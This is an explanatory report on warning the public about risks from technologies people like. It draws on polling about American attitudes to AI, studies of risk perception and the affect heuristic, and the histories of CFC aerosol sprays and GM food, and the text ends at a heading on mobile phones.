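# Persuading the public about future technology risks: framing, timing and trust

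## What is the problem of warning people about a technology they like?

Risk communication is the study and practice of telling people about possible harms so that they can judge them and decide what to do. Much of the field deals with dangers that people already recognise, such as smoking or flooding. The task changes when the harm has not happened yet and would come from a technology that people use and value. Researchers then look at risk perception, which is how likely and how bad people think a harm is, as opposed to its actual likelihood and severity. Spray cans, genetically modified food, mobile phones, social media and nuclear power have all raised the problem in some form. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises it now, and polls show that Americans use AI more every year but, oddly, feel no better about it.

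The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, has asked US adults since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) gives the answers up to June 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports how many adults ever use ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022. The table shows both series as percentages of US adults.

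| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Ever use ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | – |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | – |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 18 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 23 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 34 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 44 |

Nearly all of the rise in concern in Pew's surveys came between the 2022 and 2023 readings, and the changes since then are small enough to be sampling noise. ChatGPT use more than doubled over the same three years, so the puzzle in this series is why concern did not fall as use spread. Both columns also have a problem with question wording. Pew changed its ChatGPT question in 2026, and Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, notes that in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" after giving a short definition.

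Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University found a sharper recent turn. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of US adults now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025. Only 9% think it does more good than harm, and 52% see equal amounts of each. But the share who saw more harm than good was 40% in 2023, so opinion improved for two years and then fell back. Other answers in the May 2026 survey also became more negative. The share who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over ten years rose from 73% to 79%, and the share who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%. Fewer respondents than in 2023 said AI does worse than people at driving a car or giving medical advice, so a lower opinion of its abilities does not explain the change.

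Adults under 30 show the pattern most strongly. In Gallup's surveys, the share who see more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Over the same two years, their use of ChatGPT rose from 43% to 61%, according to Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT*.

Estimates of how many people use AI depend on what counts as use. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 49% of adults used some chatbot and 24% used one daily. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) in their jobs in May, up from 40.7% six months earlier. That use took up only 6.3% of all working hours. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) uses a stricter measure and finds that 28% of employees use AI at least weekly.

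The national averages don't establish that millions of people are using a technology they fear, because the users and the worriers may be partly different people. When YouGov (2026) polled Americans in March, 62% of those who had seen AI in use but never used it themselves expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative. Even among the under-30s, 61% use ChatGPT and 47% see more harm than good, which guarantees an overlap of only about 8%. The real overlap is probably much larger, but showing that requires both answers from the same people.

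### Three difficulties

Anyone who warns about a well-liked technology has to contend with a benefit that people feel now. In Pew's survey, 30% of adults said chatbots help their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so that is roughly six in ten users against one in ten. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 49% of American workers say AI has saved them time. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users spend less time searching and writing. Their work reminds these people of the benefit every day. But the gains are uneven. Jones (2026) points out in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that people who use AI at work are more likely to have had good jobs already, so this difficulty is much greater with some audiences than with others.

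The harm, meanwhile, lies in the future. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% of Americans think AI's effect on society over the next 20 years will be negative and 16% think it will be positive. Asked about the effect on themselves, 31% expected it to be negative and 23% positive. Ipsos found something similar about work, where Americans expect AI to damage the job market but are less likely than people elsewhere to expect it to replace them personally. A listener can therefore accept a warning about society without applying it to himself. The delay also makes a warning hard to judge. If a harm is ten years off, this year will be quiet whether the warning is right or wrong, yet a quiet year looks like evidence against it. And if people heed the warning and prevent the harm, they see what they would have seen if there had never been a danger.

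Finally, the harm may have no precedent. Criminals have stolen personal data and machines have replaced workers before, so people warning about these harms can point to past cases and count them. This may help explain why 71% of adults in Pew's survey expect AI to make their personal information less secure. Existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, has no earlier cases to count. People warning about it have to argue from analogy or from a chain of causes that most listeners cannot check. Listeners then have to judge whether the argument sounds right or whether the person making it deserves trust.

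These difficulties don't always occur together. Climate change will do harm far into the future but already has victims, and a new drug could, within weeks, cause a harm nobody has seen before. Catastrophic AI risk combines all three difficulties, so it is a hard case, and lessons from easier cases may not apply to it.

### Four things a warning might change

People who say that a warning "worked" can mean several things. It may have changed belief, so that people who thought the harm impossible now think it possible. It may have changed concern, which is how worried people say they are when asked. It may have changed salience, which is how high people rank the issue among the problems they care about. Or it may have changed action, meaning whether people use the product less, write to a representative, give money, or vote differently.

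Pollsters use different questions to measure belief, feeling, salience and action. For belief, the Sentience Institute, a think tank, asks whether people agree that robots and AI "may be harmful to future generations of people". *Polling Shows That Americans Despise AI More With Every Passing Year* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that agreement rose from 49% in 2021 to 66% in 2026. Because the statement says "may", a person can agree while thinking the chance is tiny. Pew's question about concern and excitement measures a feeling. Measuring salience requires a question that makes people choose among issues, such as asking them to name the country's most important problem, and AI has tended to rank low there. Action is the hardest to measure with a survey, because people may not do what they say they would.

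*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on opinion in North America and Europe, distinguishes what people think about a thing from how they feel about it, and notes that neither translates directly into how they act. It also describes a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 218 studies, dated 2014 to 2023. The great majority of the questions concern knowledge and beliefs, so researchers have far more evidence about what people think than about what they feel or do.

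How worried people are about a risk, how likely they think it is and how often they think about it are easy to confuse. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival; 38% said very and 35% said somewhat. Roser adds these up and concludes that 73% believe there is such a risk, which is a fair inference if "a risk" means any chance above zero. But the question did not ask how likely the threat is, so the 73% might include people who put the chance at one in two and people who put it at one in ten thousand. It also did not measure whether any of them think about the subject between polls.

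The link between concern and action is just as weak. Pew's concern figure has stayed at 50% or more since 2023 while use has climbed, so widespread worry can coexist with widespread adoption. A campaigner who tracks only average concern can also mistake a successful warning for a failure. A warning that leaves the national average unchanged might still move a few thousand people to organise, and politicians may respond to them.

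Even when polls ask about the same outcome, the answer options affect the result. Pew and Gallup both offer a middle option, and in each poll only 9% of Americans are positive about AI. When Quinnipiac respondents had to say whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said harm and 34% said good. Roser compared five random-sample surveys and found more negative than positive answers in every one, so the direction of opinion is well established, but the size of the gap is much less certain. Polls since July 2026 show the same direction. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans hold this view.

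### How researchers measure persuasion

Even a careful poll measures only current opinion. To learn whether a message changed it, researchers need some comparison with what people would have said without that message.

A survey experiment is the best way to compare people who have read a warning with people who haven't. Researchers randomly assign respondents to read either the warning or an unrelated text, or nothing, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in everything else. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the warning caused the difference. This shows the effect of one text on one set of answers, usually a few minutes later, among people who were paid to read it. It doesn't show that anyone would read the text in ordinary life, that the effect would survive an opposing argument, or that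 it would last until the next day.

Random assignment also does not make the sample representative. Many survey experiments recruit from opt-in panels, which anyone can join, and these can badly misestimate how many people hold an opinion. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth; when Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% did. In an experiment, careless answers fall about equally into both groups, so they distort the comparison less, though they can still make an effect harder to detect. The effect may also differ in the whole population.

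A cheaper design is to ask people their opinion, show them a message, and ask again, with no control group. Suppose average concern rises from 50 to 58 on a 100-point scale. Some of the increase may come from the message, and some from respondents who guess what the researchers hope to see or who take the subject more seriously after being asked about it. A control group would help separate these effects. If one that read about gardening had gone from 50 to 55, the message would account for only 3 of the 8 points. The bias can also go the other way, since some people repeat their first answer to look consistent. Pew's national trend has the same weakness. ChatGPT's arrival, the press coverage and public warnings from AI researchers all came close together around 2023, and we can't tell from the trend alone how much each contributed.

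In a focus group, a moderator talks with perhaps eight or ten people at a time, and researchers learn which words people use, what they misunderstand and which objections they raise unprompted. A few volunteers who hear one another's answers cannot show how common a view is. Some firms try to get this detail from larger samples. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults spoke their answers into a microphone and analysts sorted the transcripts. Respondents mostly opposed AI in war when asked about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but a plurality supported it when told that the US military had used AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran. Slingshot attributes the difference to one question being abstract and the other specific. That may be right, but the questions also differed in subject and in the facts they supplied, and only a survey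 experiment that varied one of these at a time could show which mattered.

Campaigns often use forced-choice message tests, in which respondents see two or more messages and pick the one they find more convincing. Researchers rank the messages by combining many of these choices. The method is quick and good at weeding out messages that people find confusing or off-putting. But one message will rank first even if none of them would change anybody's mind. It may rank first because it repeats what most respondents already think, in which case it has the least room to change opinion. To find out whether it does change opinion, researchers have to test it against a control.

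### Reading the size of an effect

Studies use different scales, so researchers usually convert their results into a common unit, the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely answers normally spread around their average. The SD effect of a message is

effect = (average in the message group − average in the control group) ÷ SD of the answers.

On a concern scale from 0 to 100 where answers have an SD of 25 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 2.5 points. If the control group averages 50, the group that read the message averages 52.5. That is half the size of what researchers usually call a small effect (0.2 SD, or 5 points here). In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who read the message will be the more concerned about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. If answers follow a bell curve, the share of people above the midpoint rises from 50% to about 54%.

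A survey experiment needs about 1,570 respondents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.1 SD at the usual significance threshold. A study with 200 in each group will usually miss an effect this small, and when it does report a significant result, it will tend to exaggerate the size.

The Pew trend is a rough benchmark for the size of a message's effect. If people's feelings about AI follow a bell curve from excited to concerned, and the spread of the curve has not changed, then the rise in the "more concerned" share from 37% to 52% means that the whole curve shifted by about 0.4 standard deviations (SD). The fall in the "more excited" share from 18% to 9% implies nearly the same shift. By this estimate, a message with an effect of 0.1 SD moves opinion, for as long as the effect lasts, about a quarter as far as American opinion moved between 2021 and 2026.

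## Why do people who enjoy a technology judge it less risky?

People tolerate more danger from things they choose. The best-known attempt to measure how much more is the American engineer Chauncey Starr's *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), which used national accident records and economic data rather than opinion surveys. Starr assumed that a society finds an acceptable balance between deaths and benefits by trial and error, so the deaths it now tolerates show what it will accept. He compared the risk of death from various activities with the benefit per person in dollars. People seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous. By that logic, people would tolerate more risk from a chatbot they choose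 to use than from software that screens their job applications.

Starr's numbers rest on little evidence. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted his data and found that risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones. The involuntary line had only four points (motor vehicles, commercial flying, electric power and natural hazards), and Starr had placed the one for natural hazards arbitrarily because he had no benefit figure for it. The two fitted lines cross, so the ratio between them depends on where one reads it, and Otway and Cohen considered any figure speculative. Starr's other evidence for a cube relation was that miners in more dangerous jobs earned more, but the relation became roughly linear once Otway and Cohen subtracted the $2 an hour that a miner would earn for the work itself. They still thought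 that personal control and the chance to avoid a danger mattered a good deal, so the direction of Starr's finding is believable even if the 1,000-fold ratio isn't.

Accident records show how dangerous an activity was, but people make decisions based on how dangerous they think it is. Use doesn't prove acceptance either, since some people keep using a product only because everyone around them does. Researchers can instead ask people directly.

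### Dread and unfamiliarity

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) surveyed 76 people from the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic group, about 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some participants rated how much each one benefited society, and others rated the risk of dying from it. All of them then said whether each risk was too high and scored it on nine characteristics, such as whether people take it on voluntarily and whether it kills many at once. Half of their judgments were that the activity or technology should be safer. This counts against Starr's assumption that people accept existing risks.

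The nine characteristics mostly fell into two clusters. Dread risk covers dangers that are likely to be catastrophic and fatal and that people fear at a gut level. Unknown risk covers dangers that are new, involuntary and delayed, and that neither scientists nor the people exposed fully understand. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online with 75 Americans in 2013 (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). The ranking of the 30 risks had barely changed in 35 years (a rank correlation of 0.83). Dread and uncertainty still explained the ranking, and dread mattered more than before.

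The table gives four of the 30 items from the 2013 study. Participants gave the least risky or least beneficial item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion. The last three columns use seven-point scales, where higher scores mean more dreaded, more controllable and more familiar.

| Item | Perceived risk | Perceived benefit | Dread | Control | Familiarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 58 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
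| Smoking | 56 | 13 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 60 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Spray cans | 23 | 18 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 4.8 |

Cars kill tens of thousands of Americans a year and nuclear power plants kill almost none, yet people told to think about the risk of dying rated nuclear power as riskier. They also found it far more dreadful, harder to control and less familiar. The number of deaths still matters, though. People rated smoking as riskier than cars, which kill fewer people, even though smoking is an old, voluntary habit that they don't particularly dread. The risk ratings came from 33 people, so the individual figures are rough.

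### The affect heuristic

If dread can raise perceived risk, liking might lower it. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that it does, because people judge a thing's risks and benefits by whether it feels good or bad. Psychologists call this mental shortcut the affect heuristic, "affect" being their word for feeling.

Suppose a researcher asks a woman how risky mobile phones are. She doesn't have at hand the facts about radiation and distracted drivers that a proper answer would need. But the words "mobile phone" bring images to mind, perhaps of talking to her sister or finding her way home, and each image carries a good or bad feeling from past experience. These feelings immediately give her an overall impression, and because it is pleasant, she answers "not very risky". When the researcher asks how beneficial mobile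 phones are, she relies on the same impression and answers "very", so her two answers agree even though she has never compared the risks with the benefits.

Among real activities, risk and benefit should rise together if they are related at all. A highly beneficial activity may be dangerous or safe, but one that is dangerous and nearly useless is unlikely to survive, because people would ban it. Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found the reverse in people's judgments in *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship Between Perceived Risk and Perceived Benefit* (1994). The more beneficial people thought an activity was, the less risky they thought it was. This link went with their general liking for the activity. People who liked it rated its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the opposite. The evidence was only correlational, though, and in 2000 Alhakami and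 Slovic were among the researchers who conceded that respondents might have worked out a net value and given it as both the risk and the benefit. Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to address that objection.

In one experiment, 54 first-year psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, chemical plants and surfing, on seven-point scales. The researchers randomly assigned 28 of them to a limit of 5.2 seconds per item and let the other 26 take as long as they wanted. Weighing pros and cons takes longer than consulting a feeling, so time pressure should make people rely more on feeling and strengthen the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit. The correlation between students' risk and benefit ratings of an item averaged −0.37 under pressure and −0.12 without it, and it was more negative under pressure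 for 19 of the 23 items. For alcohol it was −0.71 under pressure and 0.07 without. For mobile phones, then fairly new and popular, it was slightly weaker under pressure (−0.36) than without (−0.44).

A second calculation gave a weaker result. Finucane and colleagues computed the correlation between perceived risk and benefit for each student, leaving out cigarettes and solar power as extreme cases. The average was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference that fell just short of the usual significance threshold, even on a one-sided test. The students without time pressure were also fairly quick, taking about 5.5 seconds per item against 4.4, so the pressure removed about one second of thought.

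The other experiment varied what people read. Students at the University of Oregon (213 of them by one count in the paper, 219 by another) rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each and rated all three again. Students were randomly assigned to read texts saying that the risk was high, that the risk was low, that the benefit was high, or that the benefit was low. Each text discussed only risks or only benefits. The low-risk text on nuclear power, for example, described the industry's safety record and the federal regulators at every plant, but didn't mention how useful the electricity is. After students read it, their average rating of the risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of the benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

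Many people did not respond as these averages suggest. The texts moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction in only 331 of 657 attempts. Among those 331, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%. Fewer than one attempt in four therefore produced both the intended change and the predicted one.

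Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the information experiment with 1,552 people, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. They used the original texts and registered their plans in advance. The table shows how far people moved their rating, on the ten-point scale, of whichever the text left out, the risks or the benefits.

| Message of the text | Rating of the other side | Average change | Predicted direction |
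| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 | Down |
| Risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 | Up |
| Benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 | Down |
| Benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 | Up |

There was no group that read nothing, but being asked twice cannot explain why people who read about high risk and people who read about low risk changed their ratings in opposite directions. The effect of risk information on perceived benefit is solid. Information about high benefits also lowered perceived risk, which suggests that a company can make its product seem safer by advertising what it does. People who read that a technology had little benefit rated its benefit lower but did not see it as more dangerous, so calling a product overrated will probably do little to make people wary of it. All three technologies were decades old, however, and the sizes of these effects may differ for something as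 new as a chatbot.

### A harm that comes later

The images behind a feeling come largely from experience. A harm that has not happened yet has left no images of its own, except those that warnings or films have supplied. Even someone who sets feeling aside and does the sums may care little about it, because people usually give a future gain or loss less weight than the same gain or loss today. Economists call this discounting, and the simplest version uses a fixed yearly rate:

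weight today = size of the harm × probability ÷ (1 + yearly rate)^years

At a discount rate of 10% a year, a harm of 100 units that is certain to arrive in 20 years counts for about 15 units today (100 divided by 1.1 twenty times). If the harm is only 5% likely, it counts for about 0.7. If the product that causes it also gives its user one unit of enjoyment at the end of each of those 20 years, that enjoyment is worth about 8.5 units today at the same rate, roughly eleven times as much as the harm. The harm would have to exceed 1,100 units before the user had a reason to stop.

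The weights depend heavily on the discount rate. At 3% a year, the certain harm weighs 55 and the unlikely one 2.8. The 10% rate is only an illustration, and people tend to discount the first months of a delay more steeply than later ones instead of applying one constant rate. Discounting also differs from perceiving a risk as low. A smoker can believe that cancer is likely and terrible and still light a cigarette because the cancer is decades away. Discounting differs, too, from psychological distance, which is how far away an event feels in time, place, likelihood or connection to oneself.

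People also struggle with the probability in the formula. *Risk within reason* notes that they have trouble telling a chance of one in ten million from one in 100,000, although the second is 100 times as large. Someone who can't tell them apart will respond in much the same way to a warning about either. The same article proposes a thought experiment in which future generations could pay people alive today to preserve resources and the environment. Discounting gives those generations' interests almost no weight. At 10% a year, a harm of 100 units that is certain to affect somebody's great-grandchildren in 80 years counts as 0.05 units today. Discounting one's own future may be reasonable, but discounting harm to others is harder to defend.

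### Are users just weighing a real benefit?

The effect of enjoyment may not need a psychological explanation. Fox-Glassman and Weber use a formula in which a person's willingness to take a risk equals the perceived benefit minus the perceived risk, with the risk multiplied by how much that person dislikes risk. Someone who benefits greatly from a product will therefore accept a danger that a non-user rejects, without either of them making a mistake.

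The sensible-user reading explains why people use a technology, but it needs a further step to explain why they judge it less risky. Users may have learned from experience that the product is safer than outsiders think. People who already thought it safe may have been the ones who adopted it. Or people may take "how risky is it?" to mean "how bad is it on balance?" and subtract the benefits before answering. In each case, risk and benefit ratings would move in opposite directions even if feelings had no influence.

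Comparing users with non-users cannot show why people who enjoy a technology judge it less risky. In *LLMs for health* (2026), people who had heard of AI chatbots but never used them saw fewer health benefits in them than users did. Users might have discovered those benefits, might have started because they expected them, or might simply like chatbots. *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026) suggests that regular users of conversational agents learn what these systems can and cannot do, and that this may lower the risk they see. The survey did not test this explanation. It also found no significant relation between how well people understood AI and how risky they thought its decisions were, which is a little surprising if knowledge is what makes users see less risk.

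The experiments with texts provide stronger evidence because they assigned the texts at random, so neither experience nor self-selection can explain the results. But they don't rule out the third possibility, that people report benefits after subtracting risks. Someone who does this should raise the benefit rating on learning that the risk is low. Finucane and colleagues argued that an analytical reader would not change the rating of whichever side the text left out, but this holds only if the reader rates risks and benefits separately. Some texts also gave indirect information about the other side. The high-risk text on nuclear power said that somebody must store and guard the waste for thousands of years, which a reader could reasonably count as a cost.

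Time pressure is a better test of whether people subtract one from the other when they judge risk and benefit, because subtracting takes thought. If people were subtracting, a hurried group should have shown a weaker inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit, but it showed a stronger one. This favours the explanation that people judge both by feeling, but only weakly, because the study had 54 students and the difference was uncertain. People in a hurry might also fall back on an opinion they had reasoned out long before.

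The two studies of 30 activities are evidence against the idea that a general feeling colours every judgment. Fischhoff and colleagues found little systematic relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit, and Fox-Glassman and Weber found practically none (benefit accounted for 0.5% of the variation in risk). In both studies, separate groups rated risk and benefit, and each was told to ignore the other. If a general feeling shaped both judgments, the inverse link should have survived, since a technology that most people like would score well with both groups. If people subtract one from the other unless told not to, the link should have disappeared, as it did. However, the 2013 task took about 90 minutes and defined risk narrowly as the risk of dying, and so much deliberation may have reduced the influence of feeling. Finucane and colleagues list the 1978 study by Fischhoff and colleagues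 among those that had found the inverse link, despite its result.

Mood could distinguish the two readings, because a passing mood contains no information about natural gas. Efendić and colleagues found that the inverse link was somewhat stronger among people who said they felt pleasant. But an earlier experiment that they cite, by Västfjäll and colleagues in 2014, found that a negative mood strengthened the link. Both results suggest that feeling plays some part, but they conflict on which mood strengthens the link. Both readings also predict that low-benefit texts will raise perceived risk, so the finding that they don't can't distinguish the readings either. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people may know that useless technologies are seldom dangerous. They also say that neither their study nor the original shows that feeling is the mechanism.

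Information about a technology's benefits changes how people judge its risks, and vice versa, but the reason remains unsettled. Users may be weighing risks and benefits sensibly, going by how they feel about the product, or both. A warning with better evidence about the size of the harm should change their minds if they are weighing sensibly, but if they are going by feeling, it will do little unless it also changes how they feel about the product.

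Using AI is also not the same as liking it. Americans under 30 use ChatGPT more than they did two years ago, but they are also much more likely to say that AI does more harm than good. This is consistent with the affect heuristic, which links lower perceived risk to liking a technology rather than to using it. People may also feel differently about different uses of AI. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes surveys in which people in the United States and Europe worry about privacy, jobs and the loss of human oversight while acknowledging benefits in healthcare and transport. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) summarises a representative survey of Germans by Brauner and colleagues, in which the balance of risk and benefit varied across 71 uses of AI, and people saw deciding legal cases as high in risk and low in benefit. Someone who enjoys a chatbot may therefore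 see little danger in it but a great deal in an AI judge.

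## What happened when people were warned about earlier technologies they used?

Experiments show how a short text changes people's ratings a few minutes later, but a warning about a real product competes for years with habit, advertising and rival experts. The outcomes have varied widely. Americans cut back on spray cans before any national law required it. Europeans turned against genetically modified food, while people everywhere kept buying mobile phones during a long health scare. Australia barred children from holding social media accounts, but most still use social media.

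### Aerosol sprays and the ozone layer

In the early 1970s the average American household had 30 to 40 spray cans, according to National Geographic (2013). They held hairspray, deodorant, cleaners and insecticide, and many used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to push the contents out. CFCs are not flammable or poisonous to people, which is why refrigerator makers had adopted them decades earlier.

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs rise slowly into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine is a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer would let through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. DeSombre (2000) points out in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that scientists had shown the chemistry in the laboratory, but nobody had yet seen CFCs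 thin the ozone layer or harm anyone.

The forecasts of harm combined two estimates. In 1971, researchers suggested that each 1% loss of ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year. Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975) describes a Harvard study that put the loss at 10% within 15 years if CFC use continued at the same rate. Multiplying the two gives 70,000 extra cases a year, close to the "as many as 80,000" that Molina and Rowland gave reporters.

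Molina and Rowland's scientific paper drew little public attention. As Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) recount in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, the two chemists then held a press conference with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and called for a boycott and ban of CFC sprays. CFC makers took out full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and the trade magazine *Aerosol Age* suggested that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents.

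Americans responded to the warnings about CFCs within a year. World use of fluorocarbons, the family of chemicals that includes CFCs, had been growing by about 10% a year, but it fell by about 15% between 1974 and 1975, which Resources' *Aerosol Sprays Timing the Phaseout* attributes to bad publicity. The whole fall took place in the United States, which accounted for about half of world use, so American use must have dropped by roughly 30%. Fluorocarbon releases from aerosols fell 41% before the federal ban began, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Some of that fall came from shoppers buying fewer sprays and some from manufacturers changing the propellant, so it doesn't show how many people changed their habits. A packaging consultant quoted in Healthcare Packaging's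 *A Fresh Take on Aerosols* said that many American shoppers still believed the cans contained CFCs 26 years after makers had removed them.

Politicians moved more slowly than shoppers. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) refused to ban CFC sprays by 3 votes to 2 in July 1975, and the Senate rejected a ban by 64 to 28 in 1976, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Aerosol Sprays* (1976). Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs, and other big firms followed. The National Academy of Sciences supported the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer in September 1976, and the ban on non-essential CFC sprays took effect in October 1978. By then the ban required little change, because pumps, roll-ons and cans with other propellants were already on sale. The CPSC estimated that consumers would save between $58 million and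 $240 million.

People stopped paying attention to CFCs once the aerosol sprays had gone. By the mid-1980s, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). Then British scientists reported in 1985 that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957, and the "ozone hole" revived the issue. In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, announced its support for international limits. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, committing them to halve CFC production by the end of the century.

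Scholars disagree about why this went so well. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that shoppers gave up spray cans because they could easily picture skin cancer and because doing so cost them very little. He explains the treaty by costs and benefits, since US officials had calculated that ozone loss would cause over five million skin cancer deaths by 2165 and that controls would be cheap by comparison. A 2012 post on Roger Pielke Jr.'s Blog objects that this reduces the history to "an imaginary application" of cost-benefit analysis. Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise DuPont's interests. By 1986 the company earned little from CFCs, and it expected replacements to sell for five to ten times the price, but only if governments made customers switch.

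Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, argues that scientific agreement did not drive the treaty, since a key report on long-term ozone loss came out in 1988, a year after the signing. He gives more weight to cheap alternatives and to American firms that wanted their European rivals to face the same rules. But Sunstein cites a detailed international assessment from 1986, so the negotiators already had considerable scientific evidence. Grundmann's explanations mostly concern the treaty and are compatible with Sunstein's account of the shoppers.

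Cheap alternatives made the warning about CFCs easy to follow, but people still had to hear it and take it seriously. Europeans had the same evidence as Americans and could have bought the same roll-ons, and European firms exported CFC-free sprays to the United States after the ban there. Yet in most European countries the public was fairly indifferent, and governments listened to producers such as Imperial Chemical Industries in Britain. In the United States, newspapers and broadcasters covered the danger intensively, and firms advertised against CFCs.

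### Genetically modified food

Shoppers could see little benefit in the first genetically modified (GM) foods. Supporters promised farmers bigger harvests and lower pesticide costs, and hoped that new crops would reduce hunger in poor countries. Environmental campaigners warned about herbicide-resistant weeds, altered genes spreading to other plants and unknown long-term effects. The public also worried about their health and whether labels would tell them what they were eating. The evidence of harm was much thinner than for CFCs, because scientific assessments pointed to no risks unique to GM food.

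*GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2004) analysed a 1999 survey of about 1,000 people in each of 17 European countries. Respondents said whether GM food would benefit many people and whether it posed a risk to future generations. The table covers only the 4,524 who took a side on both questions, excluding anyone who was neutral or didn't know.

| What respondents saw in GM food | Share of respondents | Share of this group who would encourage it |
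| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit and risk | 18% | 52% |
| Benefit, no risk | 14% | 81% |
| No benefit, risk | 62% | 17% |
| Neither | 6% | 27% |

Among people who saw no benefit in genetically modified food, support was only 10 points higher for those who also saw no risk, compared with 29 points among people who did see a benefit. Gaskell and colleagues conclude that reassurance about safety was almost irrelevant to most Europeans, because they had no reason to want the product. In focus groups in ten countries, people asked why anyone should alter food that was already good and plentiful. Participants were generally positive about medical uses of biotechnology.

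The survey can't show that people saw no benefit in GM food before they opposed it. They might have disliked it for some other reason and then denied its benefits, as the affect heuristic predicts. Gaskell and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that campaigners' misinformation about risk led people to see no benefits. They reply that people bought mobile phones even though the press also aired health fears about those, but this assumes the two scares were about equally frightening.

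Trust is the main rival explanation. *Mad cows, mad corn and mad communities* emphasises the values of different societies and their trust in those who manage risks. The timing fits. GM soya reached Europe in 1996, the same year that British ministers, after years of assurances that beef was safe, admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people. The figures from Gaskell and colleagues suggest that trust and benefit are hard to separate, because distrustful people were less likely to see any benefit. Each extra point on a short scale of trust in government, industry and shops went with about 22% lower odds of seeing only risk rather than both risk and benefit.

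The European Union approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004. Americans were eating GM food by then with much less dispute. In the same 1999 survey, 69% of Americans agreed that GM food was useful, compared with 46% of Europeans. Gaskell and colleagues think this difference may be an important reason why GM food met less opposition in the United States. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* argues that GM food never divided Americans along cultural lines as it did Europeans.

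### Mobile phones and radiation

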